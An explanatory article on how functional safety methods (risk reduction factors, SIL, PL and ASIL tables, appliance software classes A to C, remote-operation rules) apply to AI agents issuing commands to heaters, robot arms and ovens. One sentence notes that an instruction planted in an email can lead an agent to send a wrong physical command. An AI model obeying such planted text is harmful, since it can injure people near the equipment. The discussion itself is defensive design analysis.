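# Hazard classification for deciding which physical actions AI agents may control

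## How an AI agent reaches a machine, and what functional safety means

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with machines whose safety depends on a device or program working at the right moment, such as the switch that stops a saw when someone opens the guard. Engineers grade each function by the harm that could follow if it failed, and the grade determines how dependable the function has to be. The practice developed around relays and later around software that people wrote line by line. It now also has to cover AI agents, which are language models that choose and issue commands through software tools with little or no human direction at each step. Some of those commands end at an actuator, a device that changes the physical world on command, such as a valve, motor, heater or lock.

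AI agents already control physical equipment. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described early uses of its Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for connecting agents to physical devices. An agent at the quantum computing company QuEra, with control over parts of a laser system, developed a controller that returns the laser to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human intervention. Another agent, at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader and a robotic arm in dose-response experiments that ran about three times faster than before.

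Which commands an agent may issue, and what must prevent a wrong command from injuring someone, are separate questions from how capable the agent is. PERA's *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety*, an essay about industrial plants, grants that AI will improve industrial performance but argues that what can happen once AI has authority over a hazardous process matters more.

### From a request to a hot element

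Suppose a person types "warm the bedroom to 75" into a home automation app, meaning 75 degrees Fahrenheit. The app sends the model this sentence, some standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the values it takes. The model produces only text, in this case a tool call, which is a short structured message that names a tool (set temperature), a target (the bedroom heater) and a value (24, if the model has converted to Celsius, which the heater uses). Nothing physical happens until an ordinary program around the model reads the message and runs the tool.

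The open-source program Home Assistant offers language models an interface of this sort. A model can use it to read and control the devices the owner has exposed, but not to perform administrative tasks. Outside AI applications can also connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from 2024 that an Anthropic employee likened to USB, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (2026). Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* integration groups tools into sets, some of which work only for administrators.

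The command then passes to a driver, the software that turns a general instruction into the message a particular make of heater accepts. Home automation programs often split this job. Home Assistant's *Climate* component provides the general thermostat functions, and separate integrations connect to the devices. The heater's own controller, a small chip, stores 24 as its target, reads a temperature sensor, and switches a relay on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The relay and the heating element make up the actuator. The control loop keeps running for hours without further commands from the agent. Many heaters also contain a thermal cut-out, a heat-sensitive switch in the supply to the element, which opens at a fixed temperature whatever the controller is doing.

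A designer could place a limit at any of these points, and each limit has its own gap. The temperatures below are only illustrative.

| Point on the path | A limit for the heater | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | A sentence telling it never to exceed 28 °C | A model that misreads or ignores the sentence |
| List of tools and devices | The owner leaves the heater off the list | Any value at all, once the heater is on the list |
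| Check on the tool call | Ordinary code rejects any target above 28 °C | Commands that reach the driver by another route |
| Driver | The same check, for every program that uses the driver | Settings made on the heater's own buttons |
| Device controller | The chip refuses any target above 35 °C | A relay whose contacts have welded shut |
| Thermal cut-out | The switch opens when the casing gets too hot | A room that is too warm for a baby while the casing stays within its limit |

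Where a limit is placed matters because one command can reach many devices, and because the model may not be involved when a command is sent. Home Assistant's *Set thermostat target temperature* action accepts a room, a whole floor or a label as its target, so a single wrong value can go to every heater upstairs. Anthropic describes Claude learning to align a laser by trial and observation, then writing a fixed script so that the whole alignment could run as one command without the model reasoning at each step. A limit in the driver still applies while such a script runs, but an instruction in the model's prompt does not.

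Designers do not yet use all of these points equally. Nemko, a certification company with a commercial interest in the subject, considers prompting and permissions increasingly common and reports that most deployed agent systems lack any check on individual actions as they happen. Nemko gives no count to support this impression, but it is consistent with agents' origins in software work, where a wrong action is often reversible.

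### Hazard, risk and the two kinds of function

Engineers give fixed meanings to several words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Most of the definitions come from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, applies them to AI.

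Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The bedroom heater creates at least two hazards: a surface hot enough to set fire to a curtain, and a room too hot for the baby asleep in it. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, regardless of its probability, and risk combines severity with probability. A slight burn from touching the grille is fairly likely but soon heals, while a house fire is unlikely but may kill someone. An engineer might rate the two risks as similar, but would rate the fire as more severe.

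The safe state is the condition of the equipment in which the hazard is under control. For the heater, that is nearly always "off". Switching off other equipment can be dangerous. A pump that cools a chemical reactor is safe while it runs, and a robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding.

A control function runs equipment in normal use, as the heater's thermostat does. A safety function has the job of bringing equipment to a safe state, or keeping it there, when a hazard arises, and the thermal cut-out is an example. In its basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) works through the case of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the safety function must cut power to the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. That is a requirement about what the function does. A further requirement concerns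 how likely the function is to work when someone needs it, and standards express this as an integrity level. (Appliance standards also sort control functions into software classes, according to how far safety relies on them.)

Whether a system counts as control or safety depends on what it does, not on how it is labelled. IEC notes that an equipment control system may itself carry out safety functions, in which case it must meet the requirements for them. If a heater had no cut-out and a household relied on an agent to switch it off before it overheated, the agent would be performing a safety function, even if its developer had sold it as a convenience.

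Safety functions are only one way to reduce risk. IEC 61508 ranks inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. For a heater, these might be an element too weak to ignite cloth, a cut-out, and a label warning people not to cover it. Functional safety belongs to the second step. An instruction in the model's prompt to keep the room below 28 °C is much like the label, because it works only if the model follows it.

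### Random and systematic failure

Hardware wears out, and nobody can predict the day a particular relay will stick, but a manufacturer who tests thousands of relays can measure how often they do. The drilling industry's IADC Lexicon reproduces an ISO definition of *Random Failure*, in which a single failure is unpredictable but the failure rate may be predictable enough to use in calculations. Engineers respond by using better parts, or by wiring two relays in series so that one can open the circuit if the other sticks.

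A systematic failure comes from a flaw in a system's design, specification or training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If the heater's program treats a missing sensor reading as zero degrees, every heater of that model will run at full power when its sensor wire breaks, and a second chip with the same program will do the same. According to the IEC's Electropedia entry *systematic failure* (2014), such a failure has a deterministic link to its cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. The Bureau of Indian Standards notes that functional safety concentrated on random hardware failures before programmable systems, and that the spread of software moved attention to systematic ones. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software safety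 through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design faults behind them.

The same request to a language model can produce different commands on different runs, because the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and the software around it usually draws one at random. Given the earlier request for 75 degrees, a model might convert the figure to 24 °C in 97 runs out of 100 and send 75 to a Celsius heater in the other three. Training, the prompt and the tool's description together fix those odds, which are the same for every copy of the model in every house and don't change with age. Installing a fresh copy therefore wouldn't fix the problem, whereas replacing a sticking relay would. A tool description that states the unit, more training, or code that rejects 75 would help. These are all changes to the design, so the wrong choice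 is a systematic failure even though it occurs only on some runs.

Under the ISO definition, systematic failures occur with a probability of 1 once certain conditions are met, which doesn't perfectly fit this example, where the probability is 0.03. The definition fits better if the random draw counts as one of the conditions, since the same input with the same draw gives essentially the same output. A more serious objection is that the same ISO text lists human lapses from stress, tiredness or inattention among random failures, so an agent's slip could be classed as another operator's lapse. That comparison may do no harm in a rough count of slips over a fixed mix of requests, but it fails when the mix changes, because a household that starts to use Fahrenheit every day will meet the same error repeatedly.

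*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) models the wrong responses of a machine-learnt sign detector as random failures with a constant probability per image, which makes the arithmetic possible. It also acknowledges that the detector is deterministic and its failures are systematic, so in the worst case it fails on every image in a sequence. Taking another picture, or asking an agent to check its own command a second time, therefore gives less protection than multiplying the probabilities would suggest. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, point out that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. That total doesn't show whether the mistakes are scattered through the day or all happen at the same doorway.

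Such faults are also harder to find in advance in a language model than in ordinary software. A reviewer can search the heater's program for the line that treats a missing reading as zero, but there is no such line to find for the language model's rule about 75 degrees, because the model's behaviour comes more from training data than from a written specification.

### Neighbouring kinds of safety

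Electrical safety deals with shock and other direct dangers of electricity, and it relies heavily on passive protection such as insulation. Functional safety depends on units operating correctly in response to their inputs, according to Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013). IEC's guide illustrates the difference with an electric motor. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power before they overheat is an example of functional safety, but special insulation that withstands the heat is not, although it may protect against the same hazard. The scope of IEC 62061, a functional safety standard for machinery, follows this division, and IEC refers readers to separate documents for electric shock and for security measures.

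*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) uses the usual distinction, in which security prevents failures caused by attackers, and safety prevents failures caused by accidents, design flaws or anything else that doesn't involve an attacker. IEC 61508 makes the same distinction. Its second edition, from 2010, remains in force, and voting on Part 1 of the third closed on 13 November 2026. The scope of the new Part 1 (IEC, 2026) requires attention to malevolent action during the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers to separate security standards. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists the new edition as expected in early 2027. The distinction is less clear for agents, since a stranger who plants an instruction in an email that the agent reads can cause the same wrong command as an honest misunderstanding. The heater's cut-out opens in either case, provided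 the attacker cannot reach it.

Developers also train models to follow their users' instructions, refuse harmful requests and take care. This training changes which commands a model is likely to issue. Functional safety deals with wrong commands, which a model with this training can still issue. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. At the biotechnology company Genentech, no one had asked the model for anything harmful, but when protein samples foamed, it treated the problem as a software bug until researchers guided it to recognise a physical failure.

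Training still affects the risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards' report has a category for AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly, and gives the example of a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. An agent that runs the bedroom heater belongs in that category. Better training should reduce how often the cut-out has to open, but it does not affect whether the cut-out will open when the casing overheats.

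## From severity to a required integrity level

No thermal cut-out opens every time it should. One that failed one time in ten might be acceptable in a heater that could only scorch the carpet, but not in one that could burn down the house. The standards for industrial plants, machines and cars each contain a procedure for deriving a required integrity level from a hazard. The procedures look similar but consider different factors, so their levels mean different things.

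### Dividing one frequency by another

Engineers who follow IEC 61508, or its counterpart for chemical plants and refineries, IEC 61511, begin with the equipment and its ordinary control system and leave out every safety function. They estimate how often an accident would happen in that state. They then set a tolerable frequency for the same accident and divide:

required risk reduction = unprotected accident frequency ÷ tolerable accident frequency

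The answer is the risk reduction factor. The average probability that the safety function fails when called on (its PFD) may be at most one divided by this factor.

*Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (Lundteigen, 2026), a chapter for engineering students, gives the example of a tank whose pressure rises above its design limit once every five years. The tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. Dividing 1/5 by 1/10,000 gives 2,000, so a function that protects the tank on its own may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0005. That puts it in SIL 3, the third of IEC 61508's four safety integrity levels.

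Severity affects the calculation through the tolerable frequency. Suppose the same excess pressure could at worst scald someone's hand, and the company would accept that once in a hundred years. The factor would then be 20, and SIL 1 would be enough.

A tolerable frequency is a decision about how much harm to accept, so nobody can calculate it from engineering data. Lundteigen reports that offshore oil and gas companies often tolerate the loss of a main safety feature, such as the support structure or the control room, no more than once in 10,000 years. They typically set a stricter limit of once in 100,000 years for any single kind of event that could cause such a loss. Lundteigen concedes that any such threshold indirectly accepts some deaths.

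The unprotected frequency is uncertain too. It includes failures of the ordinary control system, such as a valve that closes by itself, and would include wrong commands from an agent. Companies estimate it from data handbooks, operating experience and expert judgement. Each SIL spans a factor of ten, so a tenfold error in either frequency moves the requirement by one level.

Several safeguards can share the required reduction. Lundteigen also meets the tank's target with a function whose PFD is 0.01 and a second safeguard that fails at most once in 20 calls, since 0.01 × 0.05 is 0.0005. This works only if no single fault can disable both. If the second safeguard is a purely mechanical relief valve, it gets no SIL, because the functional safety standards don't cover the design of purely mechanical equipment.

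### The four SILs

| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction factor | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | The same PFH as years of running per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 |

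PFD applies to functions needed no more than about once a year, and PFH applies to functions needed more often or operating continuously as part of normal running.

The tank's shutdown function is rarely needed. It could fail and go unnoticed for months, and the failure does harm only when the pressure rises. The accident frequency is therefore the number of demands per year multiplied by the PFD. A switch that stops a saw when someone opens the guard may face a demand every minute. If it fails, the next demand comes almost at once, so accidents could happen about as often as the switch fails. Its hourly failure rate is therefore the right measure to use.

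The two columns nearly agree at one demand a year, where a PFD of 0.01 allows one accident in 100 years and a PFH of 10⁻⁶ allows one in 114. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, attributes the factor of 10⁴ between the columns to the roughly 10,000 hours in a year. Redmill adds that a developer who claims low demand is also claiming that the equipment and its control system fail dangerously no more than once a year, which is at the limit of what anyone can test. If an agent tripped the shutdown every month, the shutdown would move from the PFD column to the PFH column.

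A function with a PFD above 0.1 falls below the SIL scale. Engineers who find they need a PFD below 0.00001 normally redesign the equipment, because they don't believe anyone can build a function that reliable. Some industries rule out SIL 4 for the same reason. Railways do use it, and Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* gives critical signalling functions as an example.

### A robot arm on the ISO 13849 graph

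Machine builders seldom have accident frequencies to divide. ISO 13849, a functional safety standard for machinery, therefore asks three questions with two possible answers each, and a branching diagram called a risk graph leads from the answers to a performance level (PL) between a and e, with e the most demanding. IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, explains how to answer them:

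- Severity is S1 for an injury that normally heals and S2 for an irreversible injury or death.
- Exposure is F2 if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spend over a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. Otherwise it is F1. Visits by several people count the same as visits by one.
- Avoidance is P1 if a person could get out of the way under specific conditions and P2 if that is scarcely possible.

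| Severity | Exposure | P1: avoidance possible | P2: avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | F1 | PL a | PL b |
| S1 | F2 | PL b | PL c |
| S2 | F1 | PL c | PL d |
| S2 | F2 | PL d | PL e |

Suppose a robot arm feeds metal castings into a drilling machine, and a worker reaches into the arm's area every two minutes to clear a tray. A light curtain, which is a row of beams across the opening, must stop the arm when someone breaks a beam. Severity is S2 because the arm could crush a hand beyond repair. Exposure is F2 because the worker reaches in more often than once every 15 minutes. Avoidance is P2 because the arm moves fast and there is a wall behind the worker. With these three ratings, the stop function needs PL e.

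Changes to the work or the machine can lower the requirement. If the worker went in once a shift for a minute, exposure would be F1 and the result would be PL d. If the arm were too light and weak to do more than bruise, severity would be S1, and the result would be PL c with the original answers on exposure and avoidance.

A claim of P1 must rest on physical facts, such as a motor that can't accelerate quickly or enough room to step back, or on a separate safety function that caps the speed. The safety function can count because designers may assume that safeguards independent of the control system work, but it then needs its own performance level. IFA rules out claims based on how slowly the program normally moves the arm, because the controls may be what has failed. An agent's instructions to move gently would not count either.

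Designers may lower the required level by one if a hazardous event is improbable, but IFA treats this option with caution. They could justify it with reliability data on the machine's ordinary controls, though IFA asks how they should judge a new component that has good figures but no practical record. They could also cite a low accident count on comparable machines. Safeguards may be the reason for that low count, so the new machine's level must not fall below the level of those machines.

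Two careful people can still disagree about the required level. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, assigns PL d to the function that stops a circular saw when someone opens its door. The blade could kill, the operator opens the door from time to time to clear metal shavings, and there is room to get away. Because the operator can get away, the graph leads to PL d only if the exposure counts as frequent. But the example then assumes one opening a day, which would be F1 under the 15-minute rule and lead to PL c.

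The performance levels correspond to bands of PFH, which allows a comparison with the SILs:

| PL | PFH | SIL with the same PFH |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

### A braking failure in the ASIL table

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, also uses three factors, with finer steps. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) through S2 (severe injuries that people will probably survive) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal). Exposure runs from E1 (situations that hardly ever arise) to E4 (situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time). Controllability is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could prevent the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

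The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or QM (quality management), which means that a carmaker's ordinary quality controls are enough. Each cell below lists the results for C1, C2 and C3 in that order.

| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B |
| S2 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C |
| S3 | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D |

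Adding the three numbers gives the same results. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM.

A car that loses braking on all four wheels at speed could kill people (S3). Cars spend much of their time at speeds where this matters (E4), and few drivers could avoid a crash (C3). The total is 10, so the requirement to prevent this failure carries ASIL D. If only the rear brakes fail, most drivers can still stop, so controllability improves to C2, the total drops to 9 and the rating is ASIL C.

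This calculation leaves out the probability that the brakes fail. The analyst assumes the malfunction occurs, and exposure describes the driving situation. Controllability depends on an attentive driver, so the analyst would need to reassess the rating if software were driving.

### The level belongs to the function

These procedures rate a requirement that something must or must not happen in a particular situation, rather than rating a brake, a motor or a robot. A car's brakes create at least one more hazard, coming on by themselves on a motorway, which an analyst would rate separately. A robot arm may need three functions, each with its own performance level, to stop it when a person approaches, cap its speed while someone is programming it, and keep it from dropping when the power fails.

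How a designer defines a safety function affects whether the machine meets the required level. IFA describes a machine in which opening a guard door stops five drives, although only two of them could hurt someone standing at that door. A function's dangerous failure rate is the sum of its parts' rates. Suppose each drive fails dangerously 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, and the door sensor and logic together fail dangerously 10⁻⁷ times an hour. With all five drives in the function, the total is 1.35 × 10⁻⁶, which is PL c. With only the two dangerous drives, it is 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is PL d. The machine is the same in both cases and still stops all five drives. IFA recommends the narrower definition, which covers only the movements that threaten a person at that place.

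For a similar reason, a component has no fixed level. Lundteigen's saw uses a contactor, a heavy-duty switch that cuts the motor's power, and a tenth of such contactors will have failed dangerously after two million operations. The contactor's mean time to dangerous failure is two million divided by a tenth of its yearly operations. That is about 55,000 years if the operator opens the door once a day, but 57 years if the operator opens it once a minute for 16 hours a day.

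Redmill therefore objects to phrases such as "a SIL 3 pump". Suppliers do sell parts with SIL certificates, and under IEC 61511 plant designers are expected to choose parts with either a certificate or a documented record of earlier use. A certificate shows that the manufacturer met IEC 61508's requirements for that part, but the designer still has to show that the whole chain, from sensor through logic to valve or motor, meets the level required for its own hazard.

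### What a level demands besides a low failure rate

Once engineers know the SIL, they have to meet three kinds of requirements. The calculated PFD or PFH must fall within that SIL's band, the hardware must tolerate enough faults, and the people who specify, build and maintain the function must work in a controlled way.

The hardware rule sets how many dangerous faults each part of the chain must survive. It depends on how well engineers understand the ways a device can fail, and on its safe failure fraction:

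safe failure fraction = (safe failures + dangerous failures that diagnostics detect) ÷ all safe and dangerous failures

Lundteigen applies the rule to a SIL 2 function with one pressure sensor, one controller and one valve. The valve is simple and well understood, so a fraction of 62% is enough for it to work alone. Controllers are usually in the less predictable class, because nobody can be certain they have found every way the software may behave, but this one passes with 95%. The sensor is in the same class but has a fraction of only 85%, so the designer must add a second sensor.

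The second sensor is necessary even if the calculated PFD was already good enough. Lundteigen sees the rule as a check on engineers who start from optimistic failure rates and so calculate a PFD that the plant never achieves. An alternative route in IEC 61508 would allow the single sensor, but only with extensive records from real use. Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million hours of operation across at least ten applications. An upgrade to the device's hardware or software can invalidate those records.

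ISO 13849 restricts designers to five standard architectures. The simplest have a single channel, and the most robust have two channels that monitor each other. Because a single cause, such as overheating or dirt, can disable both channels, the design must score at least 65 out of 100 on a checklist of countermeasures.

The rules on working methods deal with systematic failures. IEC 61508 lists techniques in tables and marks many of them as mandatory, highly recommended or recommended for a given SIL. Anyone who leaves out a highly recommended technique must justify the omission. Some duties apply at every level, including independent reviews, staff training, and recalculating the PFD from failures in service. According to Redmill, even SIL 1 requires documented, repeatable development with thorough checking, and higher levels require more rigour.

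Software has no component failure rates to add up, so its integrity level depends mainly on these rules. Lundteigen gives the same reason for keeping SILs when PFD and PFH already exist. The two measures leave out some kinds of failure, depend on uncertain data, and don't help an engineer decide how to write a program or which procedures to follow.

### Why levels from different standards do not convert

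PLs and SILs are the easiest to compare, because machinery standards express both as PFH. IEC 62061, the other machinery standard, uses SILs 1 to 3, and Lundteigen obtains SIL 2 for the saw, which covers the same PFH band as PL d. The levels do not correspond one to one, because SIL 1 covers both PL b and PL c, and PL a has no equivalent. The two standards also permit different designs. Lundteigen describes a version of the saw with one door switch and two contactors, which fits none of ISO 13849's five architectures, so its designer would have to use IEC 62061.

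ASILs have no official conversion to SILs. Charts often place ASIL D beside SIL 3, but analysts assign SIL 3 by estimating how often an accident would happen without protection, and they assign ASIL D without estimating how often a part such as the brakes will fail. SIL 4 also has to cover railway accidents, which can harm more people than the worst accident behind an ASIL D rating, which involves something like a full van and whatever it hits.

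The same label can also mean different things in different documents. Redmill compared IEC 61508 with two others. In the British motor industry's 1994 software guidelines, the level depended only on how hard the vehicle would be to control after a failure. In a 1996 British defence standard, the first safety function against a catastrophic accident was SIL 4, however rare the accident. Under IEC 61508, if an explosion would happen once in 500 years without protection and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years, the safety function has to reduce the frequency by a factor of only 20, which is SIL 1.

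Rules for combining parts don't carry over between standards either. ISO 26262 lets two independent ASIL A parts together meet an ASIL B requirement. The defence standard allowed two independent SIL 3 components to make a SIL 4 function under strict conditions. Redmill had heard people apply the idea to IEC 61508 as "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", and called this dangerous. Lundteigen shows that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lets parallel channels reach a higher level than any of them alone, but only for the hardware rule. The function must still meet the PFD and working-method requirements of the higher level.

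### Criticisms and replies

The most serious criticism concerns software. In *SILs and Software*, Bishop (2005) recounts that Britain's safety regulator introduced integrity levels for programmable systems because people thought nobody could estimate the probability of systematic failures. IEC 61508 then attached failure rates to the levels, so each level came to represent both a set of working methods and the failure rate those methods were supposed to achieve. Bishop finds no technical basis for linking the methods to the rates.

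Developers who rely on the link argue in a circle. They reason that because they needed a SIL 2 system and followed the SIL 2 process, they have a SIL 2 system. Redmill credits the engineers Hamilton and Rees with pointing out this fallacy. Johnson makes the same objection in the lecture notes *Safety Integrity Levels*. People follow a recommended process because they can't measure a software failure rate, but then someone has to measure whether the process succeeds.

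Bishop tested the link on a real safety-related project that had followed a SIL 1 process. The program had 200,000 lines of new code, and the developers found about 800 faults in it, 25 of them dangerous. From the trend in discoveries, Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. To convert faults into a failure rate, Bishop used a worst-case formula:

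failure rate ≤ N ÷ (e × T)

N is the number of remaining faults, T the hours of testing under realistic use, and e the constant 2.718. This form of the formula assumes developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. With 1,060 hours of testing, the formula gives one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures.

The data come from a single project, though Bishop calls them fairly typical of SIL 1 developments. The formula is also deliberately pessimistic, and the equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. But Bishop expects the result to be at best ten times better than the bound, which would still be under 30,000 hours. The system was acceptable in use only because safeguards outside it limited the harm.

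Bishop's other objection is that larger programs have more faults, so the same techniques can't produce the same failure rate in programs of every size. By the same reasoning, a 10,000-line program developed with the same process could have met the SIL 1 target, given 10,000 hours of testing.

The same calculation partly supports IEC 61508's demand for more rigour at each SIL, because each step up requires a tenfold cut in the expected number of dangerous faults. It is unknown whether the standard's techniques achieve that cut. Bishop proposed separate names for the level of a function and the level of its software, and wanted the software's level to indicate how many dangerous faults may remain.

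Redmill responds to the misuse of SILs by defending them as a tool that is useful within its scope. A SIL is convenient shorthand for a target and a guide to how much care the developers should take. Engineers could instead work directly from the required failure rate, but Redmill doesn't recommend that. Redmill still rejects the inference from effort to failure rate as firmly as Bishop does. iESM's *Application Note 9*, a later guide for safety engineers, repeats Redmill's warning about misuse in almost the same words, so it shows that the warning has lasted but adds little independent evidence.

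Other parts of the procedure address some of Redmill's complaints. Redmill says engineers forget the hazards a safety function itself creates, as when a fire system releases smothering gas into a room full of people. The machinery procedure that IFA describes includes a check, after every protective measure, for new hazards the measure has created. Redmill also points out that a SIL doesn't cover every quality a system needs. After a momentary loss of power, one air traffic control system took about an hour to restart, and the controllers had no radar in the meantime. A requirement for quick recovery belongs in the written specification of the function, alongside the SIL. Lundteigen includes response times, behaviour after faults and the safe state in a list of what a specification should contain.

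Redmill's objection about timing is harder to answer. British law requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so they must keep adding safeguards until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They fix the SIL before design starts, but can't know what is practicable until they have compared designs and prices. A function can therefore meet its SIL and still not satisfy the law. Lundteigen describes IEC 61508 as informed by risk analysis but not determined by it alone, since regulations and national guidelines also shape the requirements. This approach allows a company to go beyond the calculated level but doesn't establish when it must.

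## How appliance standards sort control functions

Makers of household appliances seldom calculate accident frequencies. The standards they follow already list the main hazards of each type of appliance, and the makers sort control functions by how much safety depends on each one. IEC 60730 covers automatic controls such as thermostats, door locks and burner controls, and its Annex H deals with electronic ones. IEC 60335 covers whole appliances. Part 1 applies to all of them and deals with software in its Annex R, while each Part 2 adds rules for one type.

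The resulting classes, A, B and C, have no failure rates attached, unlike SILs. IEC 60730-1 doesn't explicitly require a risk assessment, according to *What Product Development Teams Need to Know* (2026), a guide from the testing company Intertek. A maker needs one only if the product's standard requires it or leaves the safety functions unclear, although many makers do one anyway. Skipping the assessment saves a great deal of work on a familiar product such as a kettle, but a hazard nobody listed may get no class.

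### Three descriptions of the same classes

Class A covers functions that safety doesn't rely on, such as a display or a timer for the user's convenience. Descriptions of classes B and C vary because each description is based on a different feature of the function.

IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2007), a one-page interpretation of subclause 22.46 of IEC 60335-1, gives the clearest test for classifying protective software. The designer assumes that the software has failed. It must be class B if the failure creates a hazard only when something else in the appliance is also faulty, and class C if the failure creates a hazard on its own.

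*Software Classes*, guidance from the chip maker Microchip, sorts code by its role in preventing hazards. Class B code prevents a hazard when something other than software goes wrong, and class C code prevents one without the help of other protective devices. Intertek instead sorts functions by the harm they prevent, assigning class B to those that prevent fire, electric shock or injury and class C to those that prevent special hazards such as an explosion.

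Three versions of an electric oven show where these descriptions agree. In the first, a program holds the set temperature, and a separate thermal cut-out opens if the oven overheats. Safety doesn't rely on the program, so the program's control function is class A.

The second oven has no cut-out. Instead, a second program on its own chip monitors the temperature and disconnects the element if the first program or its relay fails. If the second program fails alone, the first still holds the temperature, so the second program is class B under IEC's test. That test decides the class, although Microchip's wording for class C might also seem to fit because the oven has no other protective device.

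In the third oven, one program does both jobs. Its failure alone could start a fire, so IEC's test puts the program in class C, while Intertek's list puts it in class B because the harm is a fire. The interpretation sheet is an official reading of the standard, and Intertek's list is a summary for product teams. A cautious designer would use class C both for software whose failure is hazardous on its own and for any function that guards against an explosion.

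The labels have also changed. IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2022), the current edition of IEC 60730-1, defines classes of control functions, whereas older texts often use the term "software classes". In practice, software takes the class of the function it performs. Recent editions of IEC 60335-1 express the two protective grades as lists of faults that the software must control, with a general list corresponding to class B and a more detailed one to class C.

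### What each class has to survive

| Class | Faults the function must tolerate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, beyond the ordinary rules on fire and shock | Room thermostat in a heater with its own thermal cut-out |
| B | Any single fault | Door lock on a washing machine where a separate switch also stops the drum |
| C | A single fault, and a second one after it | Gas burner control |

The room thermostat is in class A for the same reason as the first oven's program. Removing the cut-out would move the thermostat to class C.

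A washing machine's lock keeps the door shut while the drum spins. If the lock's software released the door too early, a separate switch would still stop the drum when someone opened the door, so an injury requires two failures. Class B also requires the lock function to handle a fault in its own electronics. A single chip can meet this requirement if it regularly tests its memory, clock and outputs, and keeps the door locked and the motor off when a test fails.

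A gas burner control opens the gas valve, makes a spark, and closes the valve again if no flame appears within a few seconds. A program that left the valve open without a flame would let unburnt gas collect, and that fault alone could cause an explosion. Intertek describes two acceptable designs for class C: two channels, either of which can shut off the gas, or a single reliable channel with independent monitoring. A second fault must not be dangerous either, so the control normally shuts the burner down when it detects the first.

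To check a class B or C control, engineers analyze how each component could fail, then deliberately cause some of those faults and observe the results. They run the safety functions before and after exposing the control to electromagnetic interference. They also review how the manufacturer specified, wrote, tested and updated the firmware. These checks all concern faults inside the control, so they don't cover a correct instruction to heat the oven to 250 °C, whoever sends it.

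### Commands from out of sight

IEC 60335-1 has separate rules for remote operation. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2006), an amendment to an earlier edition, defines this as control by a command that can be started out of sight of the appliance, through telecommunications, sound or a bus system (shared wiring between devices). The definition excludes an infra-red handset by itself but covers a command that an agent sends through a home network, even if the person who asked for it is in the same room as the appliance.

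The amendment contains four rules for remote operation:

- The appliance needs a stop switch that is easy to see and reach (subclause 22.40).
- It must have a running time before it can start, unless it switches itself off at the end of a cycle (22.49). An oven needs a running time, but a washing machine doesn't.
- Controls on the appliance take priority over remote ones (22.50).
- Someone must first set a control on the appliance by hand to allow remote operation, and the appliance must show that it is in this mode (22.51).

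The second rule doesn't specify who supplies the running time, so an agent could send 600 minutes where the recipe calls for 60.

Most of these rules exempt appliances that can run without creating a hazard. IEC's examples include fans, storage water heaters, air conditioners and refrigerators, so an agent can start a fan without anyone going near it first. For the stop switch rule, the examples also include motors that drive awnings, gates and rolling shutters.

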